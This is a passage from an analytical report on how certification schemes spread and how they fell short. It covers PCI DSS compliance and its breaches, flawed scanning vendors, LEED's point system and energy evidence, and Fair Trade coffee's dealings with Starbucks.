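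A merchant's duties depend on how many card transactions it handles. Merchants with more than 6 million a year are Level 1 and need an annual on-site audit. Level 2 merchants handle between 1 million and 6 million, and some card brands also require them to have an audit. Smaller merchants fill in a questionnaire about their own security. Merchants at every level that take payments online also need a remote security scan every three months, according to *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020).

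At first Visa relied on fines, without much success. In December 2006, almost 18 months after the rules took full effect, only 36% of Level 1 merchants and 15% of Level 2 merchants in the United States complied, as Computerwoche's *Visa USA adds financial component to security program* reported. Visa then added rewards, budgeting $20 million for acquirers whose large merchants complied, according to American Banker's *Visa Offers Compliance Awards*. Digital Transactions reported that Visa also set deadlines of September 30, 2007 for Level 1 and December 31 for Level 2, with fines of $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each merchant that missed them.

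Merchants that missed the deadline would also lose Visa's best rates on interchange, the fee that an acquirer pays to the cardholder's bank on each purchase and passes on to the merchant. This probably mattered much more than the fines. A fine of $25,000 a month comes to $300,000 a year. Representative Yvette Clarke, who chaired the 2009 hearing, said that compliance could cost the largest merchants as much as $18 million a year, and a merchant facing a bill that size would have saved money by paying the fine. But eWeek quoted an estimate that the best interchange rates could be worth $10 million to $20 million a year to the largest merchants. These figures are all from the top of the range, so they show only that the interchange penalty was large enough to change the decision.

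Visa's published compliance rates rose sharply around the deadlines. *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008) gives most of the later figures, and Digital Transactions gives those for July 2007.

| When Visa measured | Level 1 merchants | Level 2 merchants |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006, before the new penalties | 36% | 15% |
| July 2007 | 40% | about 33% |
| Around the Level 1 deadline, autumn 2007 | 65% | 43% |
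| End of 2007 | 77% | 62% |

The Level 1 rate hardly moved for seven months, then jumped by 25 percentage points as the deadline arrived. This suggests the deadline mattered, although large retailers might also have needed most of a year to finish the work. Visa told Congress that about 90% of large American merchants had validated their compliance by March 2009.

The largest merchants had some bargaining power. Digital Transactions reported that the 326 of them in the United States accounted for half of Visa's volume. Visa therefore could not easily cut off the 75 or so that were still not compliant at the end of 2007. eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats* reports that Visa had already softened the interchange penalty before the deadline, when it became clear that many merchants would miss it. Visa kept the same criteria, but a late merchant would drop by one price tier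 and could get its best rate back by complying later.

### Who checks the merchants

Two kinds of assessor check merchants against the standard. A qualified security assessor visits the company, inspects its networks and databases, and interviews staff. An approved scanning vendor runs software that probes the merchant's website from outside. The merchant chooses and pays both. The council approves both and can remove them from its lists, a job that a separate accreditation body does in some other schemes. To be approved, a scanning vendor must pay the council a fee and find flaws planted in a test system.

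Most merchants are too small to need a visit from an assessor. They rely on the scan and the questionnaire, which gives a dishonest or careless merchant many opportunities to answer inaccurately. Rahaman and colleagues examined the longest version of the questionnaire and found that 271 of its 340 questions concern company policies or capabilities that an outside scan cannot verify. A scanner could check the answers to only 31 of the rest, about 9% of the total. They also found no direct legal penalty for answering untruthfully, although a card company may fine the merchant if a breach later exposes the problem.

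### Breaches at companies that had passed

Several companies suffered large thefts of card data after assessors had found them compliant. At Hannaford, an American supermarket chain, hackers installed software on servers for every store and copied card data as customers paid. Heartland Payment Systems and RBS WorldPay, which process payments for merchants, were on Visa's public list of compliant companies until Visa removed them after their breaches. Target also had compliant status when it lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013.

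In reply, Bob Russo, the council's general manager, told Congress in 2009 that the council's members had never found an organisation that was in full compliance when it was breached. A company could pass its assessment and then fall out of compliance by installing untested software or putting off a security update. Visa added that gaps in compliance had been "major contributors" to every breach it had reviewed at a company that had previously passed.

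This reply is weaker than it sounds, because most companies are out of compliance at any given moment. Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments, also checks many clients between their annual audits. In its 2015 report, 80% of those clients failed the interim check, according to Digital Transactions. If the standard gave no protection and hackers struck companies at random, the chance that Hannaford, Heartland, RBS WorldPay and Target would all have been out of compliance would be 0.8^4, or 41%. A longer list of breaches would be more convincing, since the chance for 20 companies is only about 1%. But an investigator who knows that hackers got in will look harder for a gap than an assessor who is checking a sample of systems.

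Verizon's data on breached companies give the council better support. Only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed theft of card data had met the requirement to track and monitor access to their systems, according to an eWeek article on Verizon's 2018 report. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* cites the same report as finding that just over half of the organisations Verizon had assessed met every requirement. So the victims seem to have had worse security than other companies. The comparison is rough, because the victims may include small businesses that no assessor had visited, and monitoring does more to reveal an intrusion than to prevent one.

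Hannaford is the hardest case for the council to explain. On February 27, 2008, the company learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. It received its certificate the next day, while the intrusion was still going on. Russo's explanation, that a company passes and then lets its security slip, does not fit those dates. Either Hannaford met the standard and the standard was not enough, or the assessor passed a company that had not met it. Sampling might explain how the assessor missed the problem. Verizon's 2015 report says that an assessment proves only that the company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the systems in the sample. That is a fair defence of the assessor, but it also means that a bank or a shopper can learn much less from the certificate than its name suggests.

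The networks also have a financial interest in whether a breached company was compliant. Visa's current rules allow it to waive penalties after a breach if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the company was out of compliance. A finding that the company fell short protects the standard's reputation and helps decide who pays. When Clarke asked for hard evidence that the standard had reduced breaches or fraud, Russo answered that the council did not keep statistics on breaches or compliance.

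### A deliberately flawed shop

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning vendors. They built an online shop from software that real merchants use and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and a merchant must fix 26 of the 29 to pass under the council's rules. The researchers then ordered scans from six commercial services, four of them approved by the council. After each scan they fixed only what the service told them to fix and ordered another, until the shop passed.

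All six services eventually certified the shop with serious flaws still in place.

| Price of the service | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

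The two services with 18 flaws left use the same scanning system, although one costs six times as much. Some of the failures were technical. None of the six services noticed that the shop sent passwords over an unencrypted connection or found the login forms that let an attacker send commands to the database. Flaws like the one in the login forms are hard to detect from outside, and the scanners appear from the server logs to have tested for them.

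Other failures are harder to excuse. All six services found that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only two made the researchers close it. The other four passed the shop anyway, so better software would not have helped. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that services may be lenient to keep customers they would lose by being strict. Their experiment cannot show that this was the reason, and six services are too few to tell whether the council's approval makes a difference. The experiment also did not cover on-site audits, which the largest merchants need.

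To see whether real shops had similar problems, the team then scanned 1,203 websites that accept card payments. They ran only 17 tests that needed few requests, to avoid disrupting live businesses. At least one flaw that should have stopped a site from passing appeared on 86% of the sites, but most of these sites had no high-risk flaw. The counts for each high-risk flaw add up to 334 sites, so at most 28% of those scanned had one, and fewer if some had several. The most common failing flaw, found on 63% of the sites, was loading program code from another company without checking that nobody had altered it, which the researchers rated as a medium risk. They also assumed, without confirming it, that the sites had passed their scans. This is likely, since banks require it. If the sites had not passed, the fault would lie with the banks that let them keep trading.

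The council passed the paper to the companies that run its test systems and told the researchers that it was trying to stop scanning vendors from learning the tests in advance. It also said that it routinely warned vendors or removed them from its list after customers complained, but merchants that want an easy pass are unlikely to complain about a lenient vendor.

### Did the founders shift the cost of fraud?

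Retailers accused the card networks of using the standard to make others pay for fraud. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' trade association, told the 2009 hearing that PCI DSS was largely "a tool to shift risk" from banks and card companies to others. Jones complained that retailers spent tens of millions of dollars on compliance and still paid for fraudulent purchases through reversed sales, fees and penalties.

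Visa answered that security was a shared responsibility and that card-issuing banks bore most of the losses from fraud, because cardholders did not have to pay for it. Neither side gave Congress a total that would settle who paid more. Visa acknowledged that it had programmes to help issuing banks recover some of their losses after a breach, so the rules did shift part of the cost away from those banks. That could be fair, because a careless shop causes losses for banks that had no control over it, and making the shop pay gives it a reason to protect card numbers.

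The retailers' best argument was that they did not want to keep card numbers. If a customer disputed a purchase, the bank could demand proof of the sale, and the shop needed the card number to find the receipt. A shop that could not produce the receipt lost the money. In 2007 the retailers asked the council to let shops keep only an approval code and a shortened receipt, which would be worthless to a thief. Hogan said the card industry dismissed the proposal without addressing its merits. If the networks' procedures caused shops to store the data, making shops pay to protect it is much harder to justify.

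The rules on encryption also favoured the banks. The standard required merchants to encrypt card data but made an exception for private networks, such as the line between a retailer and its bank. Michaels had spent three years asking to send its data encrypted, but its bank would not accept it. Jones suggested that thieves had exploited this gap in the breaches at Heartland and at the retailer TJX. Russo responded that encryption was expensive, and card industry executives said stricter rules could burden small merchants, according to CU Times (2009). That may be true of small merchants, but it does not explain why a bank would refuse encrypted data from a chain with more than 1,000 stores.

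The exception is the clearest sign that the founders' interests affected the criteria. PCI DSS applies to banks as well as merchants, and the networks depend on those banks to issue cards and sign up shops, so a rule that spares the banks an expense comes close to capture. Merchants had some say through the council, which by 2009 had more than 500 participating organisations and a board of 21 advisers, including Walmart and British Airways. But the board could only give advice, and Jones said that the card companies and banks kept all the power over the rules and fines. The criteria were strict in most other respects, and retailers' far more common complaint was that the criteria demanded too much.

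The dispute continued after the hearing. After the networks made merchants liable for some chip-card fraud in 2015, a group of shops sued, alleging a conspiracy to shift billions of dollars in costs, according to the Kansas City Fed. In June 2016 the National Retail Federation asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, to investigate the council, as reported in Fortune's *NRF Wants FTC to Investigate Credit Card Giants Over Antitrust Worries* (2016).

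The FTC had already begun to examine the assessors in March 2016, when it ordered nine of them, including PwC, Mandiant and Verizon, to explain how they worked. It asked for sample assessments, details of how assessors dealt with the companies they assessed, and information about their other services, such as investigating breaches (FTC, 2016). The orders also covered how assessors bid for work and what share of their clients they found compliant (Data Protection Report, 2016). These were sensible questions because clients choose and pay their assessors. A high pass rate alone would prove little, though, because an assessor may let a client fix its problems before the final report. The FTC issued the orders under a power to gather information for a study, so they were not accusations of wrongdoing.

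### Version 4.0.1 and the latest figures

The council has since rewritten much of the standard. Version 4.0, its largest revision, replaced version 3.2.1 in March 2024, and version 4.0.1 replaced it at the end of that year. That version was still in use in April 2026, when SAP (2026) signed a statement that one of its payment products complied with it.

Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) found that in 2023, the last full year of the old version, only 14.3% of the organisations it studied met every requirement at an interim check, down from a peak of 55.4% in 2016. Nearly all of the organisations studied in 2023 had passed an earlier assessment. Verizon thinks that preparing for version 4.0 contributed to the fall. A small sample may have exaggerated it. Verizon's percentages for the twelve main requirements all fit a sample of 63 organisations, which would mean that only nine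 were fully compliant.

Most of the others were close to full compliance. On average, 4.5% of the required controls were missing, a smaller share than in 2016, when many more organisations passed in full. An organisation fails if it misses a single control, so the rate of full compliance can fall while average security improves. The weakest area in 2023 was regular security testing, where fewer than half of the organisations had everything in place. The new version of the standard adds to that work by requiring merchants to keep a list of the scripts that run on their payment pages and authorise each one. This rule targets the kind of unchecked code that Rahaman and colleagues had found on 63% of the sites they scanned.

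## LEED: a green building label started by industry and spread by government

A building earns points under LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) for features meant to reduce environmental harm, such as efficient heating or recycled materials. If it earns enough, its owner receives a certificate. Unlike the card networks, which could penalise merchants, the non-profit that owns the scheme, the US Green Building Council, could not penalise builders who stayed away. Companies that sold building products helped LEED get started, and governments then began to require the certificate for their own buildings.

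### Founders with products to sell

In the early 1990s developers were boasting of "green" buildings, but nobody had an independent way to check their claims, according to Architect's *The Green Giant*. The developer David Gottfried first tried to define a green building through a committee of ASTM, an American standards body that works by consensus. BuildingGreen's *LEED's Distant Origins* recounts that he found the process too slow. In April 1993 he founded the U.S. Green Building Council with Michael Italiano, an environmental lawyer, and Rick Fedrizzi, a marketer at the air-conditioning maker Carrier.

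Carrier was one of several manufacturers in the founding circle. Building Design & Construction's *White Paper on Sustainability* (2003) also names Armstrong World Industries (ceilings), Herman Miller (office furniture) and Interface (carpets). All of them could expect to sell more if builders wanted efficient or less toxic products. But Rob Watson, a scientist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, chaired the committee that wrote the criteria, so the manufacturers did not control the drafting.

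The council feared from the start that trade associations would use their money and lobbying power to take it over, so it refused to admit them. Individual companies could join. The members approved version 1.0 of the criteria in 1998. By October 2003 the council had 3,376 members. Architects, engineers and other professional firms made up 67%, and product manufacturers made up 7% (244 members), too few to pass anything alone if each member had one vote.

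Those professional firms had an interest in LEED's rules, which gave a project a point for employing a LEED-accredited professional. An analysis of 38 early projects found that all had claimed it. By 2003, when more than 4,000 people held the accreditation, Building Design & Construction called the point superfluous. Carpet makers may have benefited too, because the point for low-emitting carpet relied on their trade association's test programme. Both rules also had a plausible purpose, so they are weak evidence of capture.

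### The pilot of 1998

In August 1998 the council asked for pilot projects, and the US Department of Energy paid to administer them, according to Walls & Ceilings. The first 12 buildings received certificates on March 30, 2000. ACHR News lists their owners, which included the US Navy, Pennsylvania's environmental department, the chemical company Monsanto, a food bank in Pittsburgh and a hotel in Sri Lanka. None of them was big enough to change the market, but their variety was useful because the council wanted to show that any building could qualify. The owners got publicity in return, and Herman Miller received a "Pioneer Award" for its early support.

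The pilot also showed that the first criteria were poor. Watson said that some credits were too prescriptive, that others rewarded what builders already did, and that the energy credits had too little to do with performance. The members approved a stricter version 2.0 in the spring of 2000. Buildings that had already applied could still qualify under version 1.0, so early adopters got easier terms, but only for their own projects.

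The council avoided a shortage of assessors by reviewing applications itself. Watson's committee had considered copying BREEAM, a British rating system, but decided against it partly because BREEAM needed a national network of trained assessors. LEED applicants instead sent documents to the council, which reviewed each credit and heard appeals. The council both owned the scheme and assessed applicants until 2008, when it helped set up a separate organisation to do the checking.

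### How a building earns its points

LEED versions 2.0 to 2.2 offered 69 points. A building needed 26 to be Certified, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum. The design first had to meet some prerequisites, such as complying with a national energy standard and avoiding refrigerants that destroy the ozone layer. The architects could then choose which points to pursue. Bicycle racks and showers earned one point. A planted roof also earned only one, though it costs far more and does more for the environment.

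The energy category had 17 of the 69 points. The other categories had 52, exactly the threshold for Platinum, the highest level. The library could in principle have reached Platinum without any energy points, but only by earning every other point. A basic certificate required 26 points.

Early applicants looked for easy points. Of the 38 projects, 33 earned the point for bicycle storage, and only one had a design that cut energy costs by 60%. Most planned some saving, however, and 28 earned credit for a 30% cut. The plaque was weak evidence of low energy use, because an owner could earn it mostly in other ways.

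### Governments as buyer anchors

In February 2000, a few weeks before the first 12 buildings received their certificates, Seattle became a buyer anchor by requiring Silver for new city-funded buildings of more than 5,000 square feet. Austin followed in June, Portland in 2001, and Los Angeles and San Jose in 2002. By 2003 the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides offices for the federal government, required all its new buildings to aim for Silver. At that point, governments owned half of the 948 registered projects.

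Some public buyers made weaker commitments. The Navy told its designers to use LEED but did not require certification, and it applied green design only where this did not raise the initial cost. Under such a policy, architects learn the criteria but few buildings get certified.

Other public buyers wanted more than LEED required. In September 2003 the Office of the Federal Environmental Executive, which promoted green practices across the US government, reported that the prerequisites were often minimal and that a building could do relatively poorly in some areas and still qualify. It recommended new prerequisites for saving water. California set higher minimum standards than LEED 2.0 for its state buildings. This fits the theory that buyer anchors favour stricter criteria than seller anchors do. But the GSA's minimum was Silver, which a building could reach without any energy points.

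### Private builders in California

Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined whether these policies also led private developers to use LEED. They looked at California cities between 2001 and 2008 where the policies covered only municipal buildings, so private developers did not have to follow them.

Cities with policies were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel instead grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' environmental preferences. They compared cities only within the same group, which left 26 with a policy and 180 without. These two sets of cities were also similar in income, education and solar installations, although the matching did not use those measures. The matching excluded Los Angeles and the three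 other largest cities because no city without a policy was comparable.

A second comparison covered 80 cities that had no policy but bordered a city with one. The table gives the yearly increase as a percentage of the average total that cities in each comparison had reached by 2008.

| Increase for each year since the policy began | Cities with a policy | Neighbouring cities |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 2.1 (about 30%) | 0.15 (12%) |
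| LEED-accredited professionals | 9.2 (22%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The neighbours are useful because a city with a green policy might also give private green buildings faster permits, but only within its own borders. The evidence is less firm than the table suggests, though. When Simcoe and Toffel compared growth before and after each policy, the change was statistically significant only among the neighbours. The number of accredited professionals in the neighbours had also been growing unusually fast before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about a coming policy may explain this, but the matched cities could also have differed in some unmeasured way.

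They argue that the policies broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for architects and contractors who knew LEED, and those professionals were waiting for clients. If the policies had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities, but it was not. Nor was it smaller in large cities, where suppliers already competed, as it should have been if the policies had worked by lowering suppliers' prices.

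Simcoe and Toffel estimated how strongly developers and professionals responded to each other. To isolate the effect of professionals on developers, they used policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. They assumed that these policies could affect local developers only by increasing the number of professionals working in the region. To estimate the effect of developers on professionals, they used differences in how much each city was building. Both effects were positive, as they would be in a chicken-and-egg problem.

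Their estimates allow a check of ten Kate and Niels's condition that growth sustains itself only if the product of the two responses exceeds 1. A 10% rise in private registrations led to about 12% more accredited professionals, but a 10% rise in professionals led to only about 1% more registrations. The product is 1.24 × 0.1, or about 0.12. On these figures, a government policy would increase private adoption, but the growth would soon fade without further outside demand. The calculation is crude because the two estimates cover different areas and leave out tenants, who may also care about the label. It still suggests that governments helped LEED more by continuing to order certified buildings than by a one-time boost in demand.

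Construction also suited this approach because governments are unusually large customers and a private owner can recover some of the cost through lower bills or higher rents. Public buyers of AI systems may have less influence on their market.

### Do certified buildings save energy?

In 2006 the council commissioned a study of energy use from the New Buildings Institute, a research group. Owners volunteered data on 121 buildings, and in 2008 the institute reported that certified buildings used 25–30% less energy than the national average. Brendan Owens, a vice president of the council, said the study confirmed that certified buildings used "significantly less energy", according to Engineered Systems' *Newly Released Studies Confirm Energy Savings Significant In LEED®, ENERGY STAR Buildings*. But the institute compared the median certified building with the mean of all buildings, and its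 main comparison left out 21 buildings, nearly all of them among the heaviest energy users.

Newsham, Mancini and Birt (2009), in *Green Buildings*, made a fairer comparison by pairing each of the other 100 buildings with a conventional building of similar use, size, age and climate from a national survey. The certified buildings used on average 18–39% less energy per unit of floor area, depending on how the researchers chose the pairs, but 28–35% of them used more than their conventional counterparts. Energy use did not vary with the level of certification and was only weakly related to the number of energy points. A tenant could therefore learn little about energy bills from whether a building was rated Gold or Silver. The researchers also warned that owners of efficient buildings may have been more willing to volunteer their data.

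The physicist John Scofield objected that Newsham and colleagues had given every building equal weight, whatever its size. Suppose a certified building of 10,000 square feet uses half the energy of a similar conventional one, and a certified building of 90,000 square feet saves nothing. The average saving per building is 25%, but the two buildings together save only 5%. In *Do LEED-certified buildings save energy?* (2009), Scofield recalculated the figures for the offices in the sample, weighting each building by its floor area. He also counted the energy lost in generating and delivering electricity.

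| Energy use of certified offices against their matches | Each building counts equally | Each square foot counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used in the building (35 offices) | 30% lower | 4% lower |
| Including losses in supplying electricity (32 offices) | 22% lower | 3% lower |

Neither figure in the last column is statistically significant, but with only 35 offices, some of them very large, a moderate saving could have gone undetected. The 12 offices that used more energy than their matches were mostly large and held 68% of the certified floor area. Scofield's average is the right one for judging whether LEED reduces total energy use or pollution, while Newsham's is more useful to an owner who wants to know how a typical certified building performs.

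Later data do suggest a saving. In ten American cities in 2016, about 550 certified offices used 11% less energy on site than other offices, and 7% less after counting losses in supplying electricity. Comparing them only with newer offices gave similar results. But offices certified at Silver, the minimum level chosen by the GSA and several cities, showed no significant saving. Scofield himself has since defended LEED against a study that found higher energy use in certified offices in Washington. In *Another look at "2019 energy benchmarking data for LEED-certified buildings in Washington"*, he corrected errors in the data and found that the certified offices used 14% less energy on site.

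Results were worse for renovated federal buildings. *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?* (Clay, Severnini and Sun, 2021) compared certified renovations of federal buildings with similar federal buildings and found no significant energy saving on average, although buildings with higher LEED energy scores did become more efficient. According to Smart Cities Dive, the council replied that other studies had found savings and that people often use a building more after its renovation. Heavier use could hide an improvement, but the council called its evidence for this anecdotal.

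### Scores just above the line

Builders pay close attention to the point thresholds for LEED levels. *Performance or Marketing Benefits?* (Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini, 2014) examined the scores of 5,238 new buildings certified under versions 2.0 to 2.2 and found that very few had finished one point short of a higher level.

| Level | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly at the threshold |
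|---|---|---|
| Silver (33 points) | 66 | 494 |
| Gold (39 points) | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum (52 points) | 1 | 65 |

The 39th point improves a building's performance about as much as the 38th or 40th, so the pile-up at 39 shows that owners valued the word "Gold" in itself. Matisoff and colleagues measured the effect by drawing a smooth curve through the scores away from the thresholds and using it to estimate how many buildings would have earned each score if levels did not matter. They concluded that almost 19% of the buildings had scored higher than they otherwise would have. There was no similar jump at 43 points, where no level begins.

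Matisoff and colleagues take this as good news, because owners added green features to reach the next level. But the same pattern would appear if some owners who could have earned 45 points stopped at 39 once Gold was secure. The scores alone do not show which explanation is right, or whether the last few points came from better insulation or from bicycle racks. Newsham found a weak link between points and energy use, which is a reason for caution.

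### Stricter rules after the label had spread

The council closed the largest gap in 2007, when it began to require at least two energy points from newly registered projects. For a new building, this meant a design that would cost 14% less to run than one that just met the national standard. From the 2009 version onwards, owners also had to report their buildings' actual energy use for five years. Critics had complained that the council certified predictions, and these reports could have answered them, but a decade later the council had not published the data or any analysis of them.

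Version 5, which the council released in April 2025, devotes about half of its points to reducing carbon emissions. Platinum buildings must now meet specific requirements for efficiency, renewable energy and the emissions from making building materials, and points elsewhere can't substitute for these. The council thus tightened its criteria after governments had come to rely on them. But it took seven years from version 2.0 to require even two energy points, and by then cities had written the weaker criteria into their policies.

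### Certified wood and Green Globes

Timber companies complained instead that LEED favoured a competitor to their own label. A project earned a point if at least half of its wood came from forests certified under the Forest Stewardship Council's label, which environmental groups had helped to create. Wood with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative's label, which the American timber industry had started, did not count.

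The industry first tried to change LEED from outside. The Wood Promotion Network was a main sponsor of Building Design & Construction's white paper, which recommended that the council review its wood standards and reconsider its ban on trade associations. The editor said that sponsors had no control over the contents, and many of the paper's criticisms of LEED had nothing to do with wood. In 2004 the Green Building Initiative, which had timber-industry backing, acquired the American rights to Green Globes, a Canadian rating system that accepted several wood labels.

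The timber companies therefore had a rival scheme to support well before the council's members voted. In December 2010, a proposal that could have opened the LEED credit to other wood labels won a majority, but not the two-thirds it needed. The voting rule kept a strict criterion in place despite opposition from a powerful industry, but builders could still choose another scheme. Economists have studied what happens when sellers can choose among certifiers.

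Green Globes weakened LEED's position with its most important customer when the GSA recommended in 2013 that federal agencies use either scheme. Private owners and colleges could also switch, sometimes for reasons unrelated to wood. Valencia College in Florida moved a project to Green Globes in 2012, largely because LEED did not allow the air-treatment system it wanted, according to Building Design + Construction. In 2016 the council began to test a credit that accepted wood with the timber industry's label. It presented the change as a way to keep illegally logged wood out of buildings, but the change also gave the industry much of what the 2010 vote had denied it.

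## Fair Trade: a campaigners' label that came to depend on large buyers

A Fair Trade label tells shoppers that a company bought its coffee or another crop on terms designed to help farmers in poor countries. The best known term is a guaranteed minimum price. Dutch campaigners and a Mexican farmers' cooperative started the first such label in 1988. Governments could spread LEED by ordering certified buildings for themselves, but a coffee label needed shops to stock it and shoppers to look for it. Fair Trade is also unusual because shoppers choose it hoping to raise the income of the farmers who hold the certificate, whereas a hospital asks for a SOC 2 report to protect itself.

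### Max Havelaar

The Mexican cooperative UCIRI already sold coffee to small European importers that shared its aims. According to Canon van Nederland, it grew more than they could sell and urged them to find new markets. UCIRI member Isaías Martínez Morales explained the aim: "We don't need help; we are not beggars." Frans van der Hoff, a Dutch missionary, and Nico Roozen, a Dutch economist, worked with the development agency Solidaridad to create a label that ordinary companies could use. They named it Max Havelaar, after a character in a Dutch novel who opposes the exploitation of coffee pickers in what is now Indonesia, according to Fairtrade International's *Celebrating 25 Years of Fairtrade Labelling*.

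The first labelled coffee reached Dutch supermarkets on November 15, 1988, according to Canon van Nederland's *Establishment Max Havelaar*. The beans came from UCIRI. A Dutch company, Van Weely, imported them and another, Neuteboom, roasted them, according to WorldDisk's *Stichting Max Havelaar*.

The label's respectability came largely from people outside the coffee trade. The Dutch parliament had begun serving fairly traded coffee in 1987, and hundreds of organisations followed. Jan Tinbergen, a Nobel laureate in economics, became the foundation's honorary chairman. Like SOC 2, Max Havelaar started with some existing demand. Any trader or roaster that followed the criteria could join, so the label could grow much faster than the campaigners' own shops, but the founders could not easily keep out a company whose motives they doubted.

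The central criterion is a rule about price. A buyer pays

the minimum price or the market price, whichever is higher, + a premium.

Roozen recalled in Global Coffee Report's *Nico Roozen a founding father* that the minimum price in 1988 was 120 US cents. By the early 2000s it was $1.21 a pound for Central American coffee, plus a 5-cent premium for projects that farmers choose by vote, such as schools and clinics. When the market price fell to about 61 cents during the coffee crisis of 2001 to 2003, a Fair Trade buyer still owed $1.26, the minimum plus the premium. Unlike a builder earning LEED points, the buyer could not make up for paying less by doing well on other criteria.

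Campaigners in other countries copied the label. In 1997 the national bodies formed an umbrella organisation, now called Fairtrade International, which set common criteria. It introduced a shared mark in 2002, and its inspection company, FLO-CERT, became independent in 2004. The American member was TransFair USA.

### Starbucks joins under pressure

In the autumn of 1999 Global Exchange, an American human rights group, asked Starbucks to sell Fair Trade coffee in all its stores. It called its campaign "Roast Starbucks" (Gallander, 2002, *Interview with Deborah James, Fair Trade Director at Global Exchange*). In February 2000 an ABC television programme investigated labour conditions on Guatemalan plantations, some of which supplied Starbucks. On February 18 the company announced that it had bought 75,000 pounds of certified coffee (Starbucks, 2000). This was a small gesture, about 37 pounds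 for each of the 2,000 stores that later stocked such coffee.

Global Exchange went ahead with plans for 30 demonstrations. Three days before they were due, Starbucks announced an agreement with TransFair USA (PBS, 2002). Under the agreement, dated April 10, Starbucks would market certified coffee in more than 2,000 American stores. Global Exchange called off the campaign.

*Justice and Java* (2000) criticized the stores for selling the coffee as whole beans to take home but not brewing it for customers. According to Utne Reader's *A Cuppa Justice*, Starbucks would brew it for customers who asked, and promised a large campaign to teach the public about Fair Trade. TransFair USA thus gained 2,000 stores and free advertising, and Starbucks got rid of the protesters.

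Starbucks was an anchor buyer, but only a small share of the coffee it bought was certified. It committed to buying 10 million pounds of certified coffee for fiscal year 2005. According to Cultural Survival's *Commitments and Actions*, it had bought 299 million pounds of coffee the year before, so the certified share was roughly 3%. Green Mountain, a smaller American roaster, had already reached 20% and had promised students 25%.

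The same 10 million pounds made up nearly a quarter of all the Fair Trade coffee that the United States was expected to import in 2005. If the agreement had ended, TransFair USA would have lost that share, while Starbucks would have had to relabel or replace 3% of its coffee. Starbucks later raised its purchases, and in a joint announcement with the labelling bodies it said it would double them to 40 million pounds in 2009 and become the world's largest buyer of certified coffee. That amount was equal to only 13% of all the coffee Starbucks bought in 2004.

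### What a large buyer can bargain over

The price rule left little room for negotiation, because a discount for one company would have been obvious to every cooperative that sold to it. Other rules were easier to bend, such as the minimum share of its coffee that a company has to buy on Fair Trade terms before it may use the label. A 5% minimum would have required Starbucks to buy about 15 million pounds in 2004, 50% more than it promised to buy in 2005. Small roasters that sold only Fair Trade coffee had good reason to want a high minimum, since they had to compete with a chain that used the same label on a small part of its coffee.

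Large buyers can also bargain over fees. Companies pay to use the label, and one that brings a quarter of the volume can ask for a better rate. Inspection was free for producers at first, but since 2004 cooperatives have had to pay for their applications, inspections and renewals. Nothing suggests that large buyers asked for this change, but it moved part of the scheme's cost from companies to producers, who had much less bargaining power.

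Large buyers also have an interest in which farms can qualify. Fair Trade coffee had to come from cooperatives of small farmers, although the scheme certified plantations for tea and bananas. If the scheme dropped that rule, a roaster that already bought from coffee plantations could label that coffee Fair Trade without changing suppliers.

Manufacturers of mixed products care about the rules on ingredients. A chocolate bar may contain certified cocoa and ordinary sugar, so the scheme owner has to decide how much certified content earns the label and whether the manufacturer must buy certified sugar when it is available. Campaigners quoted by Common Dreams (2011) accused the American labelling body of changing its rules on both points without their agreement.

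### Co-optation or growth?

In *Weak Coffee*, Jaffee (2012) argued that large companies had co-opted the Fair Trade movement by absorbing it and blunting its demands. He argued that when a movement's main tools are certificates and labels, co-optation happens mostly through weaker standards. In *Who's The Fairest of Them All?*, Jaffee and Howard cite several other scholars who have described changes in the Fair Trade criteria in similar terms.

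Raynolds (2009) found large differences between coffee companies that used the same label. Some were "mission-driven" and built long relationships with cooperatives. Others were "quality-driven" and used Fair Trade to secure good beans. "Market-driven" corporations treated it largely as another product specification, and in some cases a partnership with farmers had been reduced to records of where the coffee came from. Shoppers could not tell from the label which kind of company had bought the beans.

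De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, examined thousands of sales by a Guatemalan association of cooperatives between 1997 and 2009, a period that includes the first nine years of the Starbucks agreement. Fair Trade sales followed the official prices closely, and there was little sign of improper certification. Up to 2009, then, dilution affected what shoppers could learn about a company from the label much more than what a farmer received for a labelled pound. Whether that makes the criteria weak depends on what shoppers take the label to show. The label accurately described the beans in the bag, but a customer who concluded that Starbucks bought all its coffee on Fair Trade terms overestimated the share by a factor of about thirty.

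Defenders of large buyers reply that farmers need sales more than virtuous customers. Forty million pounds at the 10-cent premium in force in 2009 would bring cooperatives $4 million a year, even when the market price was above the minimum. The Center for Global Development's *Is My Fair Trade Coffee Really Fair?* reports that global sales of Fairtrade products were more than six times as large in 2011 as in 2004, and that Starbucks sold a fifth of the Fairtrade coffee in the United States in 2010. A strict label that reached only committed shoppers could not have achieved this growth. But the argument holds only if the label itself makes people buy and the extra money reaches the farmers and stays with them.

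### The label's effect on sales

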